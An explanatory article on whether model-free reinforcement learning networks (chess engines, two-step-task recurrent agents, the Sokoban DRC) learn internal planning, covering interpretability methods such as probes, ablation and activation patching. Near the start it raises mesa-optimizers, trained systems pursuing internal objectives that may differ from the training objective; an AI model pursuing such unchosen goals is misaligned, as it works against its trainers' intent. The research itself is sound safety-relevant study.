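# Learned planning inside model-free reinforcement learning networks

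## What planning, search and model-free training mean

Learned planning is planning that a neural network acquires through training, without anyone programming it to plan. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and reward, a separate program has traditionally done the planning by simulating possible futures and picking the best. Some networks choose each action without such a program and still act with foresight. The best-known examples play Go, chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Researchers have measured and edited the internal activity of these networks to find out whether their foresight comes from a plan and, if so, how they form one.

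Learned planning matters because a general planner inside a network could be used to pursue goals that its trainers did not choose. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained system that itself searches for actions that score well on an internal objective, which may differ from the training objective.

### A maze with one fork

An agent stands at a fork in a small maze. The exit lies four squares due east, but the eastern corridor ends at a wall after two squares. The northern corridor leads away from the exit at first but reaches it in eight moves: two north, four east and two south.

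After each action the environment returns a number, the reward. Here it is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for anything else. The agent's aim is a high return, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, defines as the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the exit by the northern route earns 0.9⁷, about 0.48. An agent that first tries the eastern corridor and has to come back needs twelve moves and earns 0.9¹¹, about 0.31. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there on. A policy maps each situation to probabilities over actions, and a policy network is a neural network that computes this mapping.

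In model-free reinforcement learning the agent receives no map, no rule for what each move does and no planning procedure. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used a common version called actor-critic training. The network outputs a policy π (the actor) and an estimate v of the value (the critic), and training shifts its weights in the direction

(g − v) ∇ log π(a),

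where g is the return that followed action a, and the gradient ∇ log π(a) points towards weights that make a more probable. Suppose the critic's estimate at the fork is 0.40. An episode that begins with a move north and earns 0.48 makes north more likely in future, because the difference is positive. One that begins east and earns 0.31 makes east less likely. No term in the formula concerns where a move leads, and the network gets no credit for predicting it.

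Model-based reinforcement learning adds a world model, a representation of how actions change the environment. In the maze, it would include facts such as "north from the fork leads to the square above". *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree-search applications, describes two uses for a world model, background planning and decision-time planning. In background planning, the model generates imagined experience for the agent to train on. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to simulate ahead when choosing an action. Researchers have looked for this second kind inside model-free networks. The label "model-free" describes only how such a network was trained, so its weights may still encode some of the environment's rules.

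Suppose someone moves the exit into the eastern corridor. A policy that has only learned "north at this fork" fails, while a procedure that works out a route from the layout and the exit's position still succeeds. A policy that takes the goal g as a separate input is written π(a | s, g) in the notation of *Reinforcement Learning*, where s is the current state. A network could plan well for one fixed kind of goal and still lack a planner that works for every g. Some expect training to favour the general planner because one shared procedure takes fewer bits to specify than many separate habits, but that is a separate claim.

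### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is the best-known algorithm for decision-time planning in board games. It builds a tree whose root is the current state, here the fork, and whose branches are possible moves. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes how MCTS keeps a visit count and a value estimate for each action at each node, and refines the estimate with every visit.

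Each simulation starts at the root and follows promising moves down the tree. A move is promising if its estimated value is high, if the program has rarely tried it, or if a policy network rates it highly in advance. When the program reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds the position and estimates its value by playing random moves to the end of the game or by using a value network. It then passes the estimate back up the branch and starts again from the root.

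Suppose the policy network gives east a probability of 70% because the exit looks close in that direction. The first simulations go east, hit the wall and return poor estimates. Later simulations shift north, and eventually one reaches the exit. When the search budget runs out, the program plays the move with the best record. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) describes this budget as a limit on node expansions or clock time. The search corrected the network's first guess, which it could do only because it had a model of the maze in which to try the moves.

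Chess engines such as AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero combine MCTS with neural networks, but their policy networks can also play without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) compared the two settings in a tournament between engines. Search with 400 simulations per move raised Leela's rating from 2292 to 2858 and AlphaZero's from 1777 to 2470. Yet even without search, Leela's network solved 88.6% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which requires a whole sequence of correct moves.

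### Four explanations for foresight

A policy network that turns north at the fork has avoided the dead end, but quite different computations could produce the same turn.

The network may contain a collection of heuristics, which are rules of thumb that respond to features of the present situation. It could have learned that a corridor with a wall across its end is a bad choice, without representing any later step of the northern route. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network might play purely because of how it looks on the board. The paper also cites evidence that residual networks, a family that includes transformers, tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits, which makes a large collection of heuristics plausible.

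Amortisation is the storing of past computation for later use. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, beren contrasts direct optimisation, which works out an answer for the situation at hand as MCTS does, with amortised optimisation, which learns a mapping from situations to answers over many examples. Model-free reinforcement learning is a form of amortised optimisation. In an especially clean example of amortisation, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish 16, a chess engine with explicit search, to score the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games, then trained transformers to predict the roughly 15 billion scores. Without running a search program, their largest model solved 95.4% of the chess puzzles and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players, which is grandmaster level. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so memorised positions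 cannot explain the result.

An amortised network might reproduce a search engine's evaluations using heuristics, or it might have learned an abbreviated search. Jenner and colleagues raise the second possibility for this model because it resembles Leela's network in architecture and strength. Leela's network also learned from the output of tree search, run by an earlier model, so its training was not strictly model-free. beren thought that a fixed-length pass through a network without recurrence leaves little room for a powerful internal optimizer. A commenter on the post replied that nobody really knows what architecture direct optimisation requires, which seems a fair objection.

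Look-ahead is the use of information about future moves or states to choose the present action. At the fork, the network would represent some later part of the northern route, such as the final turn down to the exit, and this representation would contribute to the choice of north. Look-ahead can follow a single line of moves, whereas search requires the network to generate several candidate plans, evaluate them and select one. In a search, the network would represent both the eastern and the northern routes and pick north because its outcome scores better. Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction and note that they tested only look-ahead along one line of play. They also do not claim that Leela's network looks ahead in every position, since a network can use heuristics for easy positions and a more elaborate method for hard ones.

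### Three definitions and one agent

Much of the argument over these terms concerns one type of agent, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that updates its internal state several times before each move. Its main test is Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez and colleagues, who introduced the DRC, defined planning by behaviour, whereas many textbook definitions require explicit deliberation with a model. They considered a network that emulates such deliberation almost perfectly, and concluded that the effect matters more than the mechanism. They expected a planning agent to generalise to new situations drawn from a vast space of possible layouts, learn from relatively little data, and perform better when it has more time to compute before acting. The DRC met all three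 expectations.

An agent might pass a behavioural test without planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) named "complex learned heuristics" as the rival explanation and defined planning by what happens inside the agent. An agent plans if it forms plans, which are sequences of potential future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. They dropped the usual requirement for an explicit world model and accepted any method of predicting consequences. They judged that the DRC plans by this standard too, though their evidence is uneven. They tested whether plans influence action in experiments that measured success rates, but their evidence for evaluation is mostly examples in which a route decoded from the network runs into a problem and then changes.

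*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. The paper calls a plan causally represented if a simple model m can predict the agent's future actions from its current neural state zₜ, and if changing zₜ changes those actions to match. The prediction takes the form aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ), where aₖ is the action the agent will take in a later puzzle state sₖ. The paper defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value.

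Under these definitions, the DRC has a causally represented plan but does not search, though they have low confidence in the second conclusion. They could not find any representation of how good each plan was. The benefit of extra thinking time also did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine on the same level. They accept that the network might search with some other measure of value. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same trained network by an overlapping group, describes the network's algorithm as bidirectional search and calls the agent a mesa-optimizer. This change comes partly from new findings about the mechanism and partly from a looser use of the word "search".

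Two imaginary maze agents show how much the definitions can differ. The first has excellent heuristics. It copes with new mazes, learns quickly and improves when it has longer to process the layout, but it represents no step beyond the next. Guez and colleagues would have to count this as planning, and the other two groups would not. The second agent traces one open corridor from the fork, stores the route and walks it without predicting whether it leads to the exit. It has a causally represented plan, but it does not search or meet the evaluation condition of Bush and colleagues.

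### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Deciding between these descriptions requires evidence from inside the network. When a network processes a maze, each unit takes a numerical value called an activation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen fact from those activations. To build one for the maze, a researcher would run the agent through thousands of layouts, record the activations at the start of each, and label every square with the direction the agent later left it in. For each direction k, the probe learns a list of weights wₖ and computes the score wₖ · g from the activations g. It predicts the direction with the highest score. If it predicts well on new mazes, the activations contain information about the agent's future path.

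A good score can mislead, because the probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Bush and colleagues therefore trained comparison probes on the raw picture of the puzzle, and Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of the network with random weights. If the comparison probe scores much worse, the trained network has computed something that was not easy to read from the input.

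Even then, the network may not use the information the probe decodes. An agent that uses heuristics at the fork still needs to represent where the walls are, and their positions are often enough to predict that it will go north. The probe could therefore predict the route correctly even though the agent has no plan. To rule this out, researchers edit the activations, for example by adding the probe's weights for "east" at the fork, and check whether the agent goes east.

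The Sokoban network shows that a probe can predict an agent's behavior fairly well even when edits based on it usually fail to change that behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues scored their probes by F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, with 100 as the maximum. The probe for future box movements scored 86.4, and edits based on it redirected the agent in up to 82.5% of cases. The probe for the agent's own movements scored 72.3, but edits based on it worked in at most 20.7% of cases. A failed edit is only weak evidence that the network does not use the information, because the edit may leave contradictory information elsewhere in the network or miss the right components. When Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues edited individual channels of the network instead of using the probe, the success rate for agent movements rose to 53.2%. They concluded that the earlier probes had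 put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see what depends on it. A drop in performance is hard to interpret without a comparison, since damage almost anywhere does some harm. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues erased the memory of 37 channels that they had identified as carrying the plan, and the share of levels solved fell by 41.3%. Doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. They cleared only what each channel had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute the rest from its latest input, which kept the activations close to those that occurred in training.

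Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. For example, two mazes might differ only in a wall that blocks the northern route near its end. The researcher runs the network on the open maze, swaps in one activation from the blocked maze and lets the computation continue. If the agent now turns east at the fork, the swapped activation carried information about the far end of the route, and the agent's choice depended on it. To find suitable inputs, Jenner and colleagues looked for small changes to a chess position that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network, because they reasoned that shallow heuristics would mostly miss such changes. Patching locates important information but doesn't show what that information is, so it works best alongside a probe.

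*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two criteria, representation and causal influence, to separate planning from improvisation in language models. Under its definition, a model plans a word if an internal feature encodes the word at an earlier position and suppressing the feature there removes the word and changes the words in between. Gemma-2-2B, a small model, finished a couplet with a correct rhyme but did not meet this definition, because the features for the rhyming word began to affect the output only at the last position. Earlier work had found that a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, selects candidate rhymes before it starts the line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that language models that plan do not use the same circuit for every planning task.

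## Recurrent agents on the two-step choice task

The two-step task is a choice experiment from psychology, designed to separate habit from planning using behaviour alone. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on it by model-free reinforcement learning, and the network's choices looked like a planner's. In later analyses, a simpler strategy explained those choices better.

### A rare, rewarded trial

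Each trial begins with a choice between two options, A and B. In a simplified version of the task, A leads to a red state on 80% of trials and to a blue state on the other 20%, while B does the reverse. One state gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap without warning. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) describes the original human version, in which the common transition occurs on 70% of trials, each state offers a second choice, and the reward probabilities drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75.

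Suppose an agent values everything at 0.5. It chooses A, lands in the blue state by a rare transition and receives a reward. A habit learner credits the action it took. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, give its update as

Q(A) ← (1 − α)Q(A) + αr,

where Q(A) is the value of choosing A, r is the reward (1 or 0) and the learning rate α sets how far one outcome moves the estimate. With α = 0.5, Q(A) rises to 0.75 while Q(B) stays at 0.5, so the agent will probably choose A again.

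A planner credits the blue state instead. The value of blue rises to 0.75 and the value of red stays at 0.5. Before its next choice, the planner works out what each option is worth from where it tends to lead:

Q(A) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55

Q(B) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70

It now prefers B, the usual way to the blue state, even though A has just paid off.

To turn values into choices, Akam and colleagues use a softmax rule, which favours the better option without always picking it. With their setting for the planner, the probability of repeating A is 1/(1 + e^(−5(Q(A) − Q(B)))). Applied to both agents and all four possible outcomes of the trial, the rule gives these figures:

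| Outcome after choosing A | Habit learner repeats A | Planner repeats A |
|---|---|---|
| Red (common), reward | 78% | 68% |
| Blue (rare), reward | 78% | 32% |
| Red (common), no reward | 22% | 32% |
| Blue (rare), no reward | 22% | 68% |

The habit learner's tendency to repeat a choice depends only on whether that choice was rewarded. For the planner, a reward makes repeating the choice more likely after a common transition and less likely after a rare one. Psychologists have treated this interaction between reward and transition type as the signature of model-based control.

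### A network that adapts with frozen weights

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang et al. (2018) used the task to support their theory that the dopamine system slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, which then becomes a learning system of its own. They simulated the prefrontal cortex with a recurrent network of 48 LSTM units, which have gates that control what they store, keep and pass on. At each step the network received the current observation, its previous action and the previous reward. They trained the network's weights with an actor-critic method.

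The network trained for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. The transition probabilities stayed at 80% and 20%. One state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these reward probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping at the start of every trial. The researchers then froze the weights and ran 300 more episodes. In these episodes, the network could respond to a swap only through its recurrent activity, which carried information from one trial to the next.

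This arrangement is an example of meta-reinforcement learning. A slow algorithm changes the weights over many episodes, and the network's activity comes to implement a faster algorithm that works within an episode. The two algorithms can differ greatly. In another of the team's simulations, a gambling task with changing odds, the learning rate used in training was 0.00005, while the rates estimated from the trained network's choices were orders of magnitude larger.

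On the two-step task, the frozen network's choices showed the planner's crossed pattern, and this result held across eight networks trained from different random starting points. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's reward prediction errors, the gaps between expected and actual outcomes, with those of two reference algorithms, the planner and a habit learner. The planner's errors explained 89% of the variance in the network's errors. After the researchers removed what the two algorithms' errors had in common, the habit learner's errors explained almost none.

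The second comparison has a weakness, though. The reference planner used the true rules of the task to track the probability that a given state was currently the good one. A network that tracked the same probability without planning could also have matched the planner's prediction errors.

### Habits that look like plans

Akam and colleagues had described this problem three years earlier for animal and human experiments. They simulated several agents and found that the crossed pattern can arise without planning.

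Even the simple habit learner produces some of this pattern in the simplified task. When one option has a clearly higher value, the agent usually chooses correctly, and correct choices lead more often to rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones. On those trials the agent tends to have a strong preference already, so it is likely to repeat its choice whatever the outcome. The researchers removed this artefact by adding a term to the statistical analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices.

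A second agent uses the last outcome as a cue. It learns by model-free reinforcement to choose B after a reward in the blue state, A after no reward there, and so on. The correction does not help here, because this agent does respond to the combination of transition and reward. But it takes account of only one trial, so an analysis of several past trials can identify it. Wang and colleagues analyzed the previous five trials and reported that the pattern ruled out one model-free alternative.

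The third agent is much harder to exclude. It assumes that the task is always in one of two hidden states, "red is good" or "blue is good", and updates its belief after every outcome. Suppose it starts undecided and makes the same rare, rewarded visit to blue. By Bayes' rule, the probability that blue is good becomes

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

The agent then follows a stored rule to choose B if blue is probably good. It switches to B, as the planner does, but never works out where B would lead. Because its belief builds up over many trials, its choices also depend on trials further back, much as a planner's do.

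Reward-based training does little to favour the planner. In the original task, the habit learner earned a reward on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%. In the simplified version, the habit learner earned a reward on 59.4% of trials and the planner on 64.9%, but the hidden-state tracker did about as well as the planner. Training could therefore move a network away from simple habits without teaching it to plan.

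The amount of training also matters. Akam and colleagues thought people in the original experiments were unlikely to use such shortcuts, since they completed only about 200 trials and had learned the task's structure from instructions. The researchers were more worried about heavily trained animals, which have time to discover the link between where rewards appear and which option to choose. The DeepMind network trained for a million trials.

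The objection leaves much of the 2018 result intact. The network learned to adapt without weight changes, and it was not a simple habit learner. It also learned something about how the task works. Akam and colleagues call the hidden-state representation a form of world model that lets an agent approximate a planner's behaviour without simulating anything. But the network's choices cannot establish that it compared its options by predicting their consequences. The simplified task also has only one real choice per trial, so an agent has almost no sequence of actions to plan.

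### What the trained networks compute

Model fitting can separate the two strategies with enough data, and a simulated network can generate as much as needed. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted several families of behavioural models to their choices. Planning models and hidden-state models fit best, but only the hidden-state model predicted trial-by-trial choice probabilities consistent with the networks'. With more training, the networks came closer to the hidden-state model.

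*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) had made a more general argument for a similar view. It presents the activity of such agents as a belief state, an estimate of facts the agent cannot observe directly, and uses this to explain why the DeepMind network's behaviour appears model-based.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) made a more detailed comparison in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, plotting how far each outcome shifted a network's preference between the options against how strong the preference already was. An agent that learns values from prediction errors adjusts a lot when a reward comes from an unexpected place, while a hidden-state tracker that is already confident adjusts only a little. With the 80% and 20% reward rates, for example, a tracker that is 98% sure of red is still about 92% sure after a reward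 in blue, while an undecided tracker's confidence in red falls from 50% to 20%. The trained network's plot resembled that of a hidden-state tracker and differed from those of the planning models.

The match was close but not exact. Traces of earlier inputs slightly distorted the network's updates, and before training converged, its internal representations did not resemble any known model. Its dynamics also differed from those of animals on the same task, which is a reason not to take the network too literally as a model of the prefrontal cortex.

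I think this is fairly strong evidence that networks of this type learn to track a hidden state, although it comes from retrained networks rather than the 2018 originals.

### Reversing the transitions

The hidden-state shortcut works only if A always leads mostly to red. Akam and colleagues therefore suggested reversing the transitions from time to time, so that A starts to lead mostly to blue and B mostly to red. A reward in blue is then not enough to determine which option to choose. A planner can update its estimate of where each option leads and recalculate, but a fixed rule such as "if blue is good, choose B" fails when the transitions reverse.

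*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) used this design. Besides blocking the shortcut, the design lets researchers separate neural signals that predict the next state from those that predict reward, because the transition and reward probabilities change independently. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) simulates a variant in which a cue marks each reversal.

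Reversals make the shortcut more complicated but not impossible. An agent could track both which state is good and which way the transitions run, then store the right choice for each of the four combinations. A heavily trained network might well learn to do this. Limiting the training would make it less likely but would also yield less data. Neural recordings could help where behaviour remains ambiguous.

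### Recurrent networks that plan in mazes

Mazes have many more combinations of layout and goal than the two-step task, so storing an answer for each one is less practical. Several recent neuroscience models use recurrent networks to plan in mazes or to choose which internal computations to run. They differ in how much of the planning procedure their designers built in.

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes a meta-reinforcement learning agent that can sample imagined action sequences, called rollouts, from its own policy. The designers supplied the rollout mechanism, but the agent learned when to use it. In a navigation task, it learned to use rollouts when the benefit justified the time they took. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an extension of this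 kind, in which imagined experience comes from a learned model of the environment and changes the policy by altering the network's activity rather than its weights.

*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) generalises the idea of choosing when to think. Its network can take physical actions or "mental actions", which leave the environment unchanged and query a separate module. The module might recall a memory or simulate a future action, and each query incurs a small penalty. Here, too, the designers built the module that simulates, while the network learns which queries are worth making.

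Planning structure can also develop without a supplied rollout mechanism. Neuroscientists trained recurrent networks on 4 × 4 mazes in which the reward on every square changed at random between moves. The networks received the full reward schedule before starting a six-move route. Training scored only the next action, yet simple decoders could read the agent's later positions from the network's activity before it had moved. The connections between the activity patterns for successive positions had a correlation of 0.91 with the layout of the maze, compared with 0.72 for other layouts. When the researchers strongly stimulated the representation of one square on a slightly worse route, the network switched to representing that entire route while the stimulation lasted.

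Networks trained to reach a stationary goal did not reliably form these representations, and they failed when the rewards changed with every move. Networks trained on changing rewards could also solve the stationary version. Other networks were trained with a new layout on every trial and received the wall positions as input. They planned nearly as well using one fixed set of weights.

These maze networks provide much better evidence of internal planning than the two-step agents, but they learned by imitating an optimal agent's actions rather than from reward. The researchers expected reinforcement learning to give similar results but did not test this.

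## The Sokoban agent's behaviour on new puzzles and with more thinking time

Unlike the maze networks above, which learned to copy an optimal player, the Sokoban agents learned from reward alone. The first evidence that they plan came from how they played. Guez and colleagues tested their network, the DRC, on unfamiliar levels, on levels with more boxes, and with extra time to think before its first move. A second team repeated the test with extra thinking time and noticed that the agent often walks in circles before it touches a box.

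### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls, floor, boxes and targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box one square by stepping into it if the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once. The levels in these studies use a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge. Each has four boxes and four targets, and any box can go on any target.

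A box in a corner is stuck for good. A box against an outer wall can only slide along it, so the level is lost unless a target lies along that wall. Other mistakes take longer to show. Pushing a box onto the nearest target earns a reward but may block the only passage to a target behind it. Bush and colleagues point out that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method solves every level efficiently as the boards grow, but this matters little for boards as small as these.

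An agent could do well on a fixed set of levels by memorising solutions. To prevent this, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a program that generates random levels. Fewer than 0.7% of the 40 million levels it produced were repeats. Guez and colleagues used the same procedure to build a public collection called Boxoban, which has three grades of difficulty:

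| Set | Levels | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 for training, 100,000 for testing | Straight from the generator |
| Medium | 450,000 for training, 50,000 for testing | A small DRC failed them in ten attempts |
| Hard | 3,332 | A larger DRC, trained on easy and medium levels, failed them in ten attempts |

The difficulty grades record which levels earlier networks failed to solve. The researchers wiped the small DRC's memory at every step, so it could not carry a computation over from one move to the next. A "medium" level is one that a network with very little time to compute fails to solve, which makes these levels a favourable place to look for a benefit from extra computation.

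### How the DRC computes a move

The DRC preserves the layout of the puzzle throughout its computation. An encoder with two convolutional layers turns the picture of the level into 32 grids called channels, each with one number per square. A convolution calculates the number at each square from a small patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board, so what the network learns about a box beside a wall in one place also applies elsewhere.

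The encoded picture then goes to a stack of ConvLSTM layers. A ConvLSTM is a version of the LSTM, the gated memory unit in the two-step networks, that repeats across the grid. Every square has its own memory cells, and the gates that control them depend on neighbouring squares. At each update, a cell and its output change as follows:

new cell = forget gate × old cell + input gate × candidate

output = output gate × tanh(new cell)

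The gates lie between 0 and 1 and the candidate between −1 and 1. If a cell holds 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.4, the cell's new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.52. A cell keeps its value when the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, so it can hold information over many moves. Taufeeque and colleagues later found future box pushes stored in some of these channels.

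A DRC(D, N) has D layers and runs through the whole stack N times before each move. One run through the stack is a tick. Each layer has its own weights, and every tick uses the same set again. If s is the state of all the memory cells and outputs, i is the encoded picture and f is one tick, then a DRC(3,3) goes from one environment step t − 1 to the next by

s(t) = f(f(f(s(t − 1), i(t)), i(t)), i(t)).

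The picture stays the same during the three ticks, but the network's state changes. The network keeps this state between moves, so after a move it can continue a computation it began before the move.

The layers use patches of 3 × 3 squares, so a signal can spread by one square per layer, or three squares per tick and nine per environment step. A winding route may be much longer than nine squares, which is one reason more ticks could help. As a shortcut, the network also takes the mean and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds a summary back to every square. When Guez and colleagues removed this shortcut, the network learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance.

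After the last tick, the network passes the top layer's output and the encoded picture together through a layer of 256 units. It computes the policy and the value from that layer's output. The design has no built-in search tree, simulator or list of candidate plans.

### Training and the price of a step

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with IMPALA, a distributed version of the actor-critic rule described in the first section. During training, 200 copies of the agent played in parallel, and IMPALA corrected for experience generated with slightly older weights. The agent received 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing it off and received 10 for finishing the level. It also received a small penalty at every step.

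The size of that penalty matters for what follows, and the published figures differ. Guez and colleagues give 0.01, as do Bush and colleagues for their own agent. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) give 0.1 in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* for the DRC(3,3) they trained for two billion steps to replicate the original.

Their results confirm the larger penalty of 0.1 per step. A solved level is worth 14 points before penalties, and episodes last at most 120 steps. Their agent solved 99.3% of levels, so with a penalty of 0.01 per step it would average more than 12.5 points. They report an average of 10.52. With a penalty of 0.1, this implies about 34 steps per level, close to the median solution length of 30. Guez and colleagues report levels solved rather than points, so their penalty figure cannot be checked this way.

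### New levels, few levels and more boxes

In 2017, agents with an explicit world model seemed to have an advantage in Sokoban. Weber and colleagues' agent, I2A, learns to predict the next picture from the current picture and an action. Before each move, it simulates a few steps for every possible first action and feeds a summary of the results to its policy network. It solved 85% of levels, while a standard model-free network solved fewer than 60%. When the researchers replaced the world model with one that returned the current picture, the agent did far worse.

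Guez and colleagues then trained several kinds of network on the unfiltered levels and tested them on new ones:

| Network | Planning structure in the design | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Learned model with simulated moves | 21% | 84% |
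| LSTM without a spatial grid | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Tree of predicted states | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Repeated updates of square values | 12% | 56% |

The comparison puts I2A, which had reached 90% in its original form, at a slight disadvantage. Guez and colleagues trained its world model alongside the policy instead of beforehand, and they used a fixed set of levels. The value iteration network does much better on simple grid navigation, the kind of task it was built for. After a million steps, it solved 80% of layouts, against 30% for the DRC, although the DRC finished slightly ahead.

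The DRC's 99% is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. The ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves, solved 96% of the same levels, and an ordinary convolutional network solved 92%. New levels from the same generator share many local patterns with old ones, and a convolutional network applies what it has learned about a pattern wherever it appears, so good heuristics might solve many new levels without planning. Explicit search also solved more of the hard levels than the DRC did alone. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them in ten hours, while a DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick per move, solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

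To test learning from little data, Guez and colleagues trained two sizes of DRC on only 10,000 distinct levels. The agents replayed these levels many times, so the data were limited only in variety. The gap between success rates on training levels and new levels was 6.5% for the DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for the smaller DRC(1,1). Planning could explain the difference, since a general procedure transfers better than memorised responses. But the larger network also generalised better when the researchers trained both sizes to imitate an expert, so the advantage seems to come at least partly from the architecture.

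In the test with more boxes, agents trained on levels with four boxes had to solve levels with up to seven on a grid of the same size. At seven boxes, the success rate fell by 3.5% for the DRC(3,3) and by 18.5% for the DRC(1,1). I2A's success rate had fallen by 34% in the same kind of test, from 87% to 53%.

This result is impressive for the DRC(3,3), but it also reveals a problem with using the test to detect planning. I2A, the only one of the three agents that certainly simulates future moves, performed worst. Its simulations covered only five steps, while Weber and colleagues found that their best agents needed about 50 to finish a level. The test evidently measures how well an agent's method handles a more crowded board, not whether the method involves looking ahead.

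### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues tested the computation more directly by giving trained agents extra thinking time, forcing them to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The picture did not change, so the network received no new information, but its recurrent layers continued to run. On medium levels, the DRC solved about 5% more puzzles. An LSTM without the spatial grid did not improve, so memory alone is not enough. A ResNet cannot benefit because it starts its computation afresh at every step and would produce the same output each time.

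Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found nearly the same effect in their replication. Their DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of the medium levels with no thinking steps and 81.3% with six (18 extra ticks), a gain of 4.7 percentage points. More steps brought no further improvement. Bush and colleagues also saw a benefit on medium and hard levels in a DRC they trained separately, so the effect is not specific to one training run. The replication was less successful for the DRC(1,1), whose learning curve did not match the original, though it also gained from thinking time.

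Most levels turned out the same way with or without the extra time. A level-by-level breakdown shows where the gain came from:

| Effect of six thinking steps | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Failed before, solved now | 6.87% |
| Solved before, failed now | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower return | 5.26% |
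| Failed both times | 16.50% |

With extra thinking time, the agent solved about 29% of the levels it would otherwise have failed, and failed about 3% of those it would otherwise have solved. On one of the levels that it solved both times but with a lower return after thinking, the agent started with a different box and wasted time walking back. A search program that kept the best plan found so far would rarely do worse with more time. The DRC's losses suggest that it usually improves its answer by thinking longer, but has no reliable safeguard against replacing a good answer with a worse one.

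In one rescued level, the agent without thinking time first pushes a box one square to the right. When it then moves a second box to its target, a third box can no longer reach its target. With thinking time, the agent moves the second box first and solves the level. On average across all the rescued levels, after thinking the agent takes longer to place its first three boxes and less time to place the fourth.

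Garriga-Alonso and colleagues interpret this as a shift away from greedily rushing the nearest boxes to targets and trapping the rest. The slower start fits that explanation well. The timing of the fourth box is weaker evidence. The agent never has all four boxes on targets at once in a level it fails, so few failed attempts provide a time for the last box.

If the agent plans, we might expect harder puzzles to need more thinking. The researchers ran A* on each level, which took between a few seconds and 15 minutes, and measured difficulty by the length of the optimal solution and the number of positions A* examined. Levels that the DRC solved only after more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. The number of positions examined was a poor predictor of how many thinking steps the DRC needed.

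This rules out that the DRC's computation closely resembles that particular search, but not that it searches in some other way. A* ranked positions by the distance from each box to its nearest target, and a program with better heuristics would have examined different positions. A 30-move solution also gives the DRC(3,3) only 90 ticks, whereas Monte Carlo tree search needed about 25,000 simulated moves per level to solve 87% of puzzles in the experiments by Weber and colleagues. If the DRC searches, it must consider many squares at once or discard most possibilities without examining them.

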